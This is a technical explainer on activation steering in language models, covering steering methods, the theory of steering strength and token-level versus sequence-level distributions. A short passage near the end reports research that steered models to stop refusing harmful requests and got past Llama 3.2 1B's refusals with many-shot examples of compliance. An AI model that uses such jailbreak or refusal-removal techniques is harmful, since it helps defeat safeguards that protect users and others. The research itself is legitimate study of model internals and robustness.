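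The methods also differ in which token positions they change. Activation addition changes a few positions in the prompt, and CAA changes every position after the prompt. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) adds a feature at every position, including chat-formatting tokens, whereas *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) adds one only to generated tokens. Steering the prompt alters its stored keys and values, so it can change how the model interprets the request as well as how it writes the answer.

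The unit of steering strength differs between methods. A strength of 2 adds twice the mean difference in CAA and two standard deviations in inference-time intervention, while Lu and colleagues scale their vector by the average length of the stream at that layer. Even a vector of fixed length can have different effects within one text. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* tested a Qwen model whose stream had an average length of 1,577 at prompt positions and about 840 at generated ones. A vector of length 1,000 was therefore 63% of the stream's average length in the prompt and 119% in the answer.

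### Fixed additions and set-points

Suppose that activations had only two coordinates, the first for politeness and the second for topic. Activations from polite texts average 3 on the first coordinate, with a standard deviation of 1, and those from impolite texts average −1. A classifier puts the boundary halfway between the two averages, at 1. The activations A = (−2, 1) and B = (0, −1) are on the impolite side, and C = (4, 2) is already polite.

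The mean-difference vector is (4, 0), and fixed addition at a strength of 1 adds it to all three. The two set-point methods in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* use ρ = h · v̂, the activation's extent along the unit-length direction v̂. They change nothing unless ρ is below the boundary m. Steer-to-target moves the activation to a chosen value s:

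h′ = h + (s − ρ)v̂ if ρ < m.

The target is s = μ⁺ + ασ⁺, where μ⁺ and σ⁺ are the mean and standard deviation of ρ on examples with the property. Mirror projection reflects the activation across the boundary:

h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂ if ρ < m.

With s = 3 for steer-to-target (α = 0) and α = 1 for the mirror, the results are as follows.

| Activation | Before | Fixed vector | Steer-to-target | Mirror projection |
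|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−2, 1) | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | (4, 1) |
| B | (0, −1) | (4, −1) | (3, −1) | (2, −1) |
| C | (4, 2) | (8, 2) | (4, 2) | (4, 2) |

The fixed vector puts A and B on the polite side, but it pushes C to 8, five standard deviations above the average polite text. The later layers may never have received such a value in training. The push also weakens the topic because of normalisation. The topic coordinate stays at 2, but it falls from 45% of C's length to 24%.

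Both set-point methods leave C unchanged. Steer-to-target creates a jump at the boundary, moving an activation of 0.9 to 3 but leaving one of 1.1 where it is. Mirror projection has no jump but reverses the order, so A, which starts out ruder than B, ends up more polite.

Lu and colleagues avoid both effects with activation capping:

h′ = h + max(τ − ρ, 0)v̂.

This raises every activation below a threshold τ to τ and leaves the rest unchanged. They set τ to the 25th percentile of the values they measured while the models played characters or answered as themselves. They had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect, and the best settings covered 8 of 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

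If you want to remove a property, it may seem natural to set ρ to zero, which gives h′ = h − ρv̂. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, object that zero is an arbitrary reference point. In the example, removing "politeness" moves A from −2 to 0, which makes it more polite. They measure instead from r⁻, the average activation without the property:

h′ = h − ρv̂ + (r⁻ · v̂)v̂ + αr,

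where r is the mean difference. Now α = 0 puts every activation at −1, the impolite average, and α = 1 puts every activation at 3. Since this set-point works in both directions, it also moves C down from 4 to 3.

Clamping sets a sparse autoencoder feature to a chosen value t. If the feature's current value is z and its decoder row is w, clamping changes the activation h to h + (t − z)w. *AxBench* (2025) found that this worked worse on average than adding w at a fixed strength.

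### Rotation

All the methods above can change the length of the activation. Rotation keeps the length and changes only the direction. To reach a cosine similarity c with v̂, the simplest version, called spherical linear interpolation, computes

h′ = ‖h‖ (c v̂ + √(1 − c²) u),

where ‖h‖ is the length of h and u is the unit vector along the part of h at right angles to v̂. With c = 0.8, A becomes about (1.8, 1.3), B becomes (0.8, −0.6) and C becomes (3.6, 2.7). Their politeness coordinates differ, but once the model rescales them to the same length, all three have the same politeness. A rotation is therefore a set-point for the angle. It can also overcorrect, since C's cosine was 0.89 to begin with and the rotation lowered it. It changes the topic coordinate as well, which an addition along v̂ doesn't.

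*Angular Steering* (2025) rotates only the part of the activation that lies in one fixed plane, so it can't always reach the desired angle. In *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026), Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues ask which of all the vectors with the right length and angle disturbs other features least. They measure the disturbance as

(h′ − h)ᵀ Σ (h′ − h),

where the matrix Σ gives more weight to directions in which the model's activations are usually large. If Σ weighted all directions equally, the simple rotation would be optimal. Because real activations are uneven, their method searches for a different endpoint with the same angle.

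### Learned maps

Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, replace the vector with a trained map called LinEAS. Each coordinate z of an activation has its own scale ω and shift b:

z′ = ωz + b.

With ω = 1, this adds b to the coordinate, and with ω = 0, it sets the coordinate to b. Values of ω between 0 and 1 move every activation's coordinate part of the way towards b/(1 − ω). For example, ω = 0.5 and b = 1.5 halve each coordinate's distance from 3, so politeness values of −2, 0 and 4 become 0.5, 1.5 and 3.5.

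They place maps after many layers and train them together by gradient descent, so that each map is fitted to work with the others. Their toxicity experiments used only 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. For each coordinate at each layer, the training procedure sorts the values from the steered toxic sentences and the values from the unsteered harmless ones, then reduces the squared differences between the two sorted lists. This aims to match the whole distribution of values, whereas a mean difference matches only the average. An optional penalty pulls ω towards 1 and b towards 0, so that most coordinates stay unchanged.

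Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, use scaling alone and change at most 100 coordinates. They choose the coordinates that are most consistently higher or lower in the better of two paired examples. In one attention head of Llama 2 7B, scaling a single coordinate raised accuracy on yes/no questions from 70.5% to 74.5%, while steering all 128 coordinates gave 73.7%. This was the best coordinate in a sweep, so some of its lead may be luck, but other coordinates in the same head made the answers worse. Scaling also has no effect on a coordinate that is zero.

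### Strength that depends on the input

You can also keep the vector and vary the strength. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (DSAS), multiply the change at each token by a gate g(h) between 0 and 1:

h′ = (1 − g(h))h + g(h)T(h),

where T is any steering method. The gate is a logistic classifier that estimates how much an activation resembles the unwanted examples. In the two-dimensional case, g might be 1/(1 + exp(ρ − 1)). The fixed vector of length 4 would then move A by 3.8, B by 2.9 and C by only 0.2.

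They train the gate to distinguish the unwanted examples from a control set of examples that should stay the same. The control set can differ from the examples of desired behaviour. For example, if the aim is to make a model mention pears whenever the subject is fruit, the control set should consist of texts on other subjects. They train the gate on the average activation of each sentence, because nobody has labelled which tokens make a sentence toxic, but they apply it to single tokens. When they trained gates and LinEAS maps together without a penalty for changing the control examples, the gates stayed close to 1 everywhere.

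Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, steer as strongly as they can while keeping the activation typical of the desired examples. They first reduce the activations to a few principal components. They then choose the largest α that keeps h + αv within a set distance of the average of the desired examples. The limit is the distance within which 95% of those examples fall. The distance accounts for how much the examples vary in each direction, and they find α by solving a quadratic equation. If no value of α brings the activation within the limit, they use the one that brings it closest.

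If politeness were the only coordinate and the distribution were normal, the limit would be about 5 (1.96 standard deviations above 3). The method would move A, B and C all to this value at the edge of the polite range, pushing even C further. With more coordinates, the limit depends on the rest of the activation. Vogels and colleagues steer only at layers where the vector classifies the examples with an F1 score above 0.7.

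### Steering as feedback control

Control theory offers a way to analyse steering over many layers. A proportional controller applies a correction proportional to the error, the gap between a target and the current state. In *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025), Nguyen, Vu and colleagues treat the layers as time steps and the mean difference at each layer as the error, so adding a multiple K of the mean difference is proportional control.

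Such a controller can't fully correct a constant disturbance. Suppose that each layer adds a disturbance w and the steering removes a fraction K of the error e:

e(k + 1) = (1 − K) e(k) + w.

The error stops changing when e = w/K. With w = 1 and K = 0.5, it settles at 2 rather than 0. A larger K reduces this steady-state error, but each correction overshoots when K is above 1, and the error grows without limit when K is above 2. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues prove a more general version for steering. Under mild conditions, if the disturbance settles down, the average error converges to a value proportional to that disturbance.

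The standard remedy adds two terms to proportional control. The integral term accumulates past errors, so the correction keeps growing until the error is zero. The derivative term responds to changes in the error and reduces overshooting. In experiments on Qwen2.5-3B and an untrained 150-layer network, the part of the error along its original direction levelled off above zero with proportional control alone. With the integral term, it overshot zero and then stayed near it, and the derivative term made the overshoot smaller.

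"Feedback" is somewhat misleading here, because the error is a difference between averages over two sets of examples, not a measurement of the text in progress. One version recomputes the averages at each layer after steering the earlier ones, so its vectors take account of previous corrections, unlike those in ordinary activation addition. Steer-to-target is closer to true feedback, since it measures each token and corrects the whole error at that layer. Later layers can still disturb the result, which may be why Lu and colleagues had to cap several layers.

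### Which linear assumptions each method needs

The methods differ in which of the five linear assumptions they need.

| Method | One direction | Serves every input | Proportional to strength | Offsets add up | Carries over to whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector (activation addition, CAA, inference-time intervention, sparse-autoencoder feature) | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
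| Function vector | Keeps | Keeps | Drops | Keeps in part | Not needed for one-word answers |
| Contrast vector for each input | Keeps | Drops | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Set-point or capping | Keeps | Keeps | Drops | Only at right angles | Keeps |
| Rotation | Keeps | Keeps | Drops | Drops | Keeps |
| LinEAS | Drops | Drops | Drops | Drops | Keeps |
| DSAS with a fixed vector | Keeps | Only where the gate is open | Drops | Drops | Keeps |
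| In-distribution steering | Keeps | Keeps | Only within the usual range | Drops | Keeps |
| Vector optimised for one sentence | Keeps | Drops | Drops | Drops | Drops |

Dropping proportionality often makes it harder to combine properties. You can add two fixed vectors at the same layer in either order and get the same activation, although their effects on the text may still interfere. Two set-points conflict unless their directions are at right angles. If the directions are 60 degrees apart, moving an activation by 2 along the second also moves it by 1 along the first, so it misses the first target. With LinEAS, the order also matters, because the second map rescales the shift made by the first. Rodríguez and colleagues nevertheless induced two concepts at once by applying two sparse maps in sequence. This presumably worked because each map changes few coordinates. Todd and colleagues found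 that sums of function vectors can, to some extent, trigger combined tasks.

Nearly all the methods assume that effects on single tokens carry over to whole texts. Set-points and gates reduce the risk of repetition somewhat, because they stop steering once the activations are in the desired range, whereas a fixed vector keeps the same strength however often the model has repeated a word. But they monitor only the activations, and a model can repeat itself while its activations stay in that range.

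## Theory: what adding a vector does to the next token

How an added vector affects the next token depends on how much of the network still has to process it. If only the unembedding remains, you can calculate the effect exactly. Normalisation and later layers make the effect depend on the prompt as well.

### Adding a vector just before the unembedding

Imagine a model without final normalisation. The unembedding W is a matrix, so adding αv to the last activation h gives

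W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv.

Wh is the list of original logits. αWv adds an offset to each token's logit, and because it doesn't involve h, the offsets are the same after every prompt. As with the DExperts offsets, the log-odds are exactly linear in α and the effects of two vectors add up. But a vector can't produce every list of offsets, because tokens with similar rows in W get similar offsets.

Real models normalise the activation first. Let z be the unsteered logits and u the logits that the model would compute from v alone. With root-mean-square normalisation, the steered logits are

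z′ = (‖h‖ z + α‖v‖ u) / ‖h + αv‖.

This is a weighted mixture of the two lists, and the weights depend on h. In the earlier example, "good", "bad" and "long" had logits of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose v alone would give them logits of 0, 2 and 0, and v is at right angles to h. The log-odds of "bad" against "good" then change as follows.

| Strength α | Without normalisation | h as long as v | h three times as long as v |
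|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.32 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.34 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.58 | 0.71 |
| Very large | No limit | 2 | 2 |

The last two columns could describe two prompts after which the unsteered model gives the three tokens identical probabilities. At a strength of 1, "bad" overtakes "good" after one prompt but not the other. As α grows, the probability of "bad" levels off at 79%, the value v alone would give it.

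### Adding it at an earlier layer

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the last activation of a model steered at an earlier layer as

h + αv + R(α),

where h is now the stream at the steered layer. R(α) is the sum of everything the later layers add after reading the steered stream, and R(0) is what they would have added anyway. The difference between the two can strengthen the vector, cancel it or point somewhere else entirely.

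R(α) has no simple formula, but you can work out what happens at very large and very small strengths. Each layer normalises its input, so R(α) stays within fixed bounds while αv keeps growing. Taimeskhanov and colleagues use this to prove that the logits approach u as α increases, so the next-token probabilities become the same after every prompt.

At very small strengths, any smooth network responds almost linearly. The change in the logits is roughly αJv, where J is a matrix of derivatives. It is therefore no great discovery that a weak vector has an effect proportional to its strength. But J depends on the prompt, so nothing guarantees that the effect has the same size, or even the same sign, from one prompt to the next. Nor does smoothness tell you how far the straight part of the curve extends. (In a model with a router, it can end abruptly where the vector changes which experts run.)

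### A simplified model of steering strength

To study the range in between, Taimeskhanov and colleagues leave out both normalisation and R(α). Their model stores a vector for each training text, rather than computing it with layers, and multiplies it by W to get the logits. They reason that a large network is flexible enough to produce whatever vectors fit the data, so training adjusts the stored vectors directly.

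They also simplify the data. A concept is a set of tokens, such as lower-case letters, capitals or Greek letters in their example, and every token belongs to exactly one concept. Each text contains only one concept, although the next token may come from another. A token has a fixed probability after any text of its own concept and a lower fixed probability after any other text. They assume the model has learned these probabilities perfectly. They concede that real texts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a list of tokens.

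The steering vector is the mean difference between texts with the target concept and an equal number of texts without it. Since this model is linear, the vector adds α times the difference between the two groups' average logits. The logits of a perfectly trained model are the true log-probabilities plus a constant, so the probability of token z becomes

P_α(z) = P(z) exp(αM(z)) / Σ P(z′) exp(αM(z′)),

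where the sum runs over all tokens z′. The score M(z) is the average log-probability of z after texts with the concept minus its average log-probability after texts without it. It is positive for every token in the target concept, and zero or negative for all others.

This has the same form as the DExperts formula, except that the log-ratio comes from two sets of texts instead of two extra models. To the extent that a real model resembles this one, a mean-difference vector serves the same purpose as an expert and an anti-expert but requires no training.

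### Why most tokens rise and then fall

In this example, three tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% and scores of 0, 1 and 2. The last column gives the probability-weighted average score at each strength.

| Strength α | Token with M = 0 | Token with M = 1 | Token with M = 2 | Average M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 54% | 25% | 21% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 35% | 27% | 37% | 1.02 |
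| 2 | 9% | 19% | 71% | 1.62 |
| 3 | 2% | 9% | 90% | 1.88 |

The middle token belongs to the target concept, yet strong steering makes it less likely than it was at the start. The reason is that a token's probability changes at the rate

P_α(z) · (M(z) − average M).

The average score keeps rising with α because steering moves probability towards tokens with high scores. A token's probability rises until the average exceeds the token's own score, and then falls. For the middle token, this happens at α = 0.97. Tokens with the highest score gain probability at every strength, while those with the lowest score always lose it. Every other token's probability has a single peak, which comes at a larger α for target tokens because their scores are higher. If the prompt already favours the concept, the average starts higher and the peaks come at a smaller α.

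The target concept's total probability never falls as α increases. In the table, the combined probability of its two tokens rises along an S-shaped curve, from 30% to 65% at α = 1 and 91% at α = 2. The concept's log-odds increase at a rate equal to the average score of tokens inside the concept minus the average score of tokens outside it. In this example, the rate starts at 1.33 and approaches 2 as probability concentrates on the highest-scoring token. The rate would be constant only if all tokens inside the concept shared one score and all tokens outside it shared another.

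Other concepts can also become more likely for a while as α increases. In a hypothetical example, the next letter after a text in capitals is a capital 90% of the time, lower-case 5% and Greek 5%, and after a lower-case text the capital and lower-case shares are swapped. A vector from capitals to lower case gives Greek letters a score of 0, because they are equally likely after both kinds of text. At α = 0.5, the Greek share rises from 5% to 10.5%, because capitals lose more than lower-case letters gain. At α = 1, the shares match those after a lower-case text, so Greek is back at 5%. At α = 2, it falls to 0.3%.

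Taimeskhanov and colleagues write that the probability of such a concept returns to its unsteered value at extreme strengths, but under their formula it approaches zero. In *Towards understanding steering strength*, a talk on the same results, Garreau (2026) describes the curve as a bump, which agrees with the formula.

A different choice of direction may reduce such side effects. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that the natural way to measure distance between activations is by how they affect the output. For activations that feed directly into softmax, they prove that their method, dual steering, changes a target concept while changing other concepts as little as possible.

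### What steering costs

Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts a text: it is the average of −log P for the tokens that actually come next. For small α, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that steering increases it by about

½ α² · Var(M),

where Var(M) is the variance of the scores under the unsteered probabilities, averaged over texts. There is no term in α alone, because a perfectly trained model is already at its minimum.

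When the steering strength α is small, the concept's probability rises in proportion to α and cross-entropy rises with α², so weaker steering gains more probability per unit of added cross-entropy. In the three-token example, a strength of 0.1 raises the concept's probability by 2.9 percentage points and cross-entropy by 0.0023. A strength of 1 raises the probability by 34.7 points, 12 times as much, and cross-entropy by 0.28, about 125 times as much.

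Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily makes the model worse. This is true for a perfectly trained model judged by its cross-entropy on ordinary text. A real model isn't perfectly trained, so a small push in some direction could improve its predictions. Cross-entropy on ordinary text can also rise because steering worked as intended, since a model steered towards politeness should become worse at predicting insults.

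### Checks on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the predictions on 11 models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B. They used 12 concepts, including joy, evil and mathematics, and had Gemma 3 12B generate 500 texts expressing each one. In the main tests, they compared each set with 500 texts that the steered model had generated from an empty prompt. They added the mean difference at every position of the prompt, usually at a middle layer.

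They then tracked the probabilities of the eight tokens that were most likely at a strength of 200. As predicted, most rose and then fell, while a few came to dominate. For joy, the most likely tokens at that strength included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". For lying, they included "absurd", "thieves" and "truth". These words are about lying, and a model that produces "truth" more often doesn't necessarily produce more lies.

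The tokens that came to dominate the output had the highest scores when the experimenters steered the last layer, but generally not when they steered middle layers. You would expect this if the formula describes the final step well and R(α) matters at all other layers. Steering early layers often favoured tokens that had little to do with the concept.

Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was lowest at or near zero steering strength in all the models. It levelled off at large strengths, which fits the proof that the output stops depending on the prompt. Steering towards evil also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

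The evidence for the S-shaped curve for the target concept was weaker. At each strength, the models generated 32 continuations of 12 prompts, and Gemma 3 12B judged whether the concept was present. It counted any related word, even in nonsensical text. Most curves were S-shaped, but they were less regular in Llama 2, in early layers and for harder concepts such as lying. In some cases, punctuation marks became the most likely tokens and the text degenerated. In Gemma 3 1B, the curve for evil rose early and then dipped because the judge had counted words like "cold" and "sad" as evil. Stricter instructions to the judge removed most of the early rise.

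These tests compare the shapes of curves rather than the sizes the formula predicts. Shapes are fairly weak evidence because a probability that climbs from near 0 to near 1 will often look roughly like an S, and almost any smooth curve is roughly quadratic near its minimum. The match between scores and winning tokens at the last layer is more specific evidence, and so is the lack of a match in the middle layers.

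### Log-odds that rise in a straight line

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, predict a simpler relationship: steering adds a constant amount to a concept's log-odds for each unit of strength. They assume that the log-odds are a linear function of the activation, w · h + c, as in a logistic probe. Steering then gives

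w · (h + αv) + c = (w · h + c) + α(w · v).

Each unit of α adds w · v to the log-odds, whatever the prompt. Bigelow and colleagues also assume that the directions of different concepts are nearly at right angles, which keeps v from changing other concepts. The linear formula makes the log-odds a straight line in α even without that assumption. The question for a real model is whether its later layers behave like a linear probe.

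They interpret the result in terms of Bayes' rule, under which the log-odds of a hypothesis are its prior log-odds plus the weight of the evidence. A vector that adds the same amount after every prompt acts like a change in the prior. Examples in the prompt act as evidence, with later examples adding less than earlier ones. With N examples, the law is

log-odds = aα + k + γN^r,

where a, k, γ and r are constants to fit, and r is less than 1. If a = 2, k = −4, γ = 1 and r = ½, for instance, the unsteered model needs 16 examples before it is as likely as not to show the behaviour. At a strength of 1 it needs only 4, and at −1 it needs 36. A small change in either quantity can therefore tip a model from rarely showing a behaviour to usually showing it.

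To test the law, they asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would make various statements. Before each question, they showed it up to 128 answers from a persona, such as a psychopath or someone who believes that life has no meaning. They added a CAA vector at layer 12 and measured the probability of the persona's answer ("Yes" or "No"). For each persona, they tried 29 vector strengths with each of 25 numbers of examples, and averaged each result over 100 random sequences of examples.

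They fitted the four constants to these 725 averages, leaving out two or three neighbouring strengths at a time and predicting the results for those. The average correlation between predictions and results across five personas was 0.98. It was also 0.98 for Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 70B, and 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B. For traits that the model already tended to show, such as an interest in science, the correlation was 0.87. The law also predicted how many examples it takes to reach 50%, with a correlation of 0.97 in Llama 3.1 8B.

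This is impressive for a law with four constants, but it is evidence about averages. Bigelow and colleagues say that the law fits averages better than raw data, and an average can hide large differences between prompts. Suppose two prompts start at 50%, and a unit of steering adds 1 to the log-odds after one of them and 3 after the other. The average probability is 84% at α = 1 and 94% at α = 2. A single line with a slope of 1.5 predicts 82% and 95%, close enough to look like a good fit. Testing whether individual prompts follow the law requires measurements on single inputs, which a later section covers.

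The linear relationship held only up to strengths of about 3 in either direction for the three "dark" personality traits, and about 1.5 for the two nihilistic beliefs. Beyond that, the probability of the persona's answer moved towards 50%, even after a very large number of examples. The proof about large α may explain this. The persona's answer was "Yes" to half the statements and "No" to the other half, so a model whose output no longer depends on the prompt would match it half the time.

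*Why Steering Works* (2026) accounts for the breakdown by including a factor in the law that is close to 1 at small strengths and shrinks as steering moves the activations out of their usual region. The log-odds therefore change nearly linearly at small strengths and can collapse at larger ones. But some models don't show even the nearly linear response. Bigelow and colleagues found no clear effect of steering in Phi-4-mini, and in the models that did respond, steering typically worked at only one layer or a few.

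### Activations that no prompt produces

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering almost never puts a model in a state that a prompt could reproduce exactly, even if steering and examples have interchangeable effects on the log-odds.

You can list all possible prompts one after another, so the activations they produce take up no volume in the continuous activation space. Adding a random vector to one of these activations therefore has zero probability of producing another.

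Real steering vectors aren't random, because experimenters compute them from the same weights that produce the activations. Mishra and colleagues therefore treat the model's initial weights as random. They write the squared distance between the steered activation for one prompt and the ordinary activation for another as a function of those weights. If the network uses smooth activation functions such as GELU, this function is real-analytic, meaning it equals its own Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. They therefore need only one choice of weights for which the distance isn't zero, and they construct one by hand for each case. Nikolaou and others had already shown that a finite amount of training doesn't undo this kind of result. Even if someone chooses a vector to force a match at one token, the match almost surely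 fails at the next.

The theorem concerns exact equality, so on its own it implies little about behaviour. If you added a random number smaller than a billionth to every entry of an activation, the counting argument would still apply, but the output would hardly change. Behaviour depends on how far the steered activation is from the nearest natural one, and Mishra and colleagues leave near-matches to future work.

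The theorem also doesn't cover how computers round numbers. If gpt-oss-120b stores 2,880 numbers of 16 bits each, there are 2 to the power of 46,080 possible activations at a given layer and position. Possible prompts longer than about 2,600 tokens outnumber these activations, so some prompts must share an activation. Counting alone therefore can't rule out that a steered activation matches one produced by a prompt.

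Mishra and colleagues steered three models with up to about a billion parameters, either to stop them refusing harmful requests or to give them an evil persona. They then used an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. It recovered the prompts from unsteered activations, but with steered activations it found no match even for the first token, and the distances to the candidates' activations were large. When they took the nearest token at every position anyway, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model gave it the ordinary, unsteered response. This search covers only prompts of the same length as the original.

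They also tried longer prompts, with up to 64 examples of a model complying with harmful requests. In Llama 3.2 1B, 32 to 64 examples often got past its refusals. But the more examples they added, the further the activations moved from the steered ones. When they told the model to copy a steered response, it did so word for word, but its activations still didn't match the steered ones.

A prompt can therefore produce much the same behaviour as a vector through different internal activations. Mishra and colleagues present this as an objection to treating steering and examples as equivalent. This is a good objection to the claim that the two do the same thing inside the model, but Bigelow and colleagues' law describes only the probability of an answer, and very different activations can produce the same probability.

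The theorem also doesn't show whether prompting can produce every behaviour that steering can. The clearest evidence of a gap comes from a version of Llama 3 8B trained to withstand disturbances to its activations. A simple text attack succeeded nearly as often as steering on most of the other models tested, but it never worked on this one, while steering succeeded 91% of the time. It was the only text attack tried on this model, so a better one might have worked.

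### What these models leave out

The simplified model of steering strength can't explain Bigelow and colleagues' main result. In that model, a vector is a fixed logit offset, so it makes "Yes" either more likely after every question or less likely after every question. The persona's answer was "Yes" to half the statements, so gains on one half would tend to cancel against losses on the other. But the vector at layer 12 made the persona's answer more likely overall. It must have raised the probability of "Yes" after some questions and "No" after others, which requires later layers to combine the vector with the content of the question. The theory includes this interaction in R(α), but establishes only that R(α) is bounded.

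Bigelow and colleagues' law is consistent with this because it describes the log-odds of the persona rather than of a word, but they assume the result without explaining how the later layers produce it. The law also covers only one concept and its opposite. They found a correlation of 0.96 in a task with three labels, but the vector in that task still pointed from one labelling scheme to another.

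In both theories, steering moves activations in a straight line, but the activations of real texts may lie on a curved surface. If so, a straight path leaves the surface even if it starts in the right direction. *Curveball Steering* (2026) follows curved paths instead and finds that they help most where the surface is strongly curved.

Like the algebra for DExperts, both theories also cover only a single step, with the preceding text taken as given.

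## Theory: steering one token at a time

A language model's probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for the individual tokens, each given the text before it. Shifting every token's probability correctly generally doesn't make the probabilities of whole texts correct, because the program rescales the probabilities to sum to 1 at every token without accounting for where the text can go next.

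### Two distributions from the same offsets

Let p(y) be the unsteered probability of a text y, and S(y) the sum of the offsets on its tokens. You could aim for the distribution

π_seq(y) = p(y) · exp(S(y)) / Z.

This is the sequence-level distribution. It multiplies the probability of each whole text by exp(S(y)) and rescales once. Z is the sum of p(y) · exp(S(y)) over all possible texts. Nobody can compute Z for a real model, because there are far too many texts. In practice, a program adds the offsets and rescales at every token, which gives the token-level distribution:

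π_tok(y) = p(y) · exp(S(y)) / ∏ Z_t.

Z_t is the sum, over the vocabulary, of each token's unsteered probability at position t times the exponential of its offset. It depends on the text so far. The product runs over all positions in y. Combining the two formulas gives

π_seq(y) = π_tok(y) · ∏ Z_t / Z.

Since Z is the same for every text, the two distributions agree only if ∏ Z_t is also the same for every text. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves this for the special case of temperature. Z_t is large when the model was likely to choose a favoured token at step t before steering. Token-level steering divides by Z_t, so it does not make a text more probable for having reached a point where favoured tokens are likely.

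The sequence-level distribution is a reasonable ideal for both strict rules and softer preferences. For a strict rule, it is the distribution you would get by generating unsteered texts and discarding those that break the rule. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) points out that this preserves the relative probabilities of the valid texts. For softer preferences, *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) starts from a standard reinforcement learning result. If training rewards a model for S(y) and penalises it for moving away from its original distribution, the best possible outcome has the sequence-level form.

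### Three digits with exactly one 1

*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a strict rule. A model writes three binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the string must contain exactly one 1. The three valid strings are equally likely under the model, so each should have a probability of 1/3.

Locally constrained decoding gives a token an offset of minus infinity, and so a probability of zero, if choosing it would make the rule impossible to satisfy. It then rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens. Either first digit is allowed, so each keeps a probability of 1/2. After a 1, the other two digits must be 0, so 100 has probability 1/2. After a 0, the 1 can still come second or third, so 010 and 001 have probability 1/4 each.

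| String | Unsteered | Token-level | ∏ Z_t | Sequence-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1 × 1 × 1/2 = 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 010 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1 × 1 × 1/2 = 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 100 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | 1/3 |

Here Z is 3/8, the probability that an unsteered string is valid. For 100, the identity gives 1/2 × 1/4 ÷ 3/8 = 1/3.

Researchers described a related problem, label bias, long before large language models. Wang, Liu and Liu (2020), in *Investigating Label Bias in Beam Search for Open-ended Text Generation*, explain that models which rescale at every step tend to favour states with few continuations. Many words can follow "Mr", for example, so each gets only a small share of the probability. The bias is avoidable even when a model writes one token at a time. Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2019), in *An Empirical Investigation of Global and Local Normalization*, note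 that a flexible enough model can in principle represent the same distributions whether it rescales at each step or over whole strings, provided it sees the whole input and everything it has written. In the digit example, the model would only have to choose 0 as the first digit two thirds of the time, but it is hard to find that fraction without listing all the strings.

Locally constrained decoding is common in commercial services that return structured data. It distorts the probabilities and doesn't guarantee a valid result within a fixed length. A model writing JSON can keep opening brackets until it reaches the length limit, since each bracket is allowed on its own. In one of Dang and colleagues' tests, 95.3% of outputs satisfied the required format. A mask that also accounted for the remaining length raised this to 100%.

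### A soft offset

The problem can arise without strict rules. Suppose the first token is A or B with equal probability. C always follows A, while D and E are equally likely after B. An offset of log 3, or about 1.1, triples the odds of D.

| Text | Unsteered | Token-level | Sequence-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| BD | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| BE | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.167 |

Token-level steering doesn't change the first token's probabilities, because D isn't a candidate there. Z_t is 1 after A and 2 after B, and Z is 1.5, so the identity converts the token-level probability of BD, 0.375, to its sequence-level probability, 0.375 × 2 / 1.5 = 0.5. The sequence-level distribution triples the odds of the text BD, from 1:3 to 1:1. Token-level steering triples the odds of D after B, but it raises the odds of BD only to 3:5, or 1.8 times the original odds.

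The sequence-level result makes D more common partly by making A less common. If A and B were subjects and D was a polite phrase, the model would shift toward subjects that people tend to discuss politely. Someone who only wanted politer wording might prefer the token-level result.

Temperature has the same problem. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proves that lowering the temperature isn't equivalent to sampling from the power distribution, which raises the probabilities of whole texts to a power. Suppose a model chooses "a" 40% of the time and then has only one way to continue, while it chooses "b" 60% of the time and then has ten equally likely continuations. At a temperature of 0.5, it chooses "a" 31% of the time. Squaring the probabilities of the whole texts and rescaling once gives "a" 82%, because each text that starts with "b" has a probability of only 6% before squaring.

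### Correcting the distribution, and what it costs

For a strict rule, you can generate unsteered texts until one satisfies it. This takes 1/Z attempts on average, which is fewer than three for the binary digits but a million if only one text in a million satisfies the rule.

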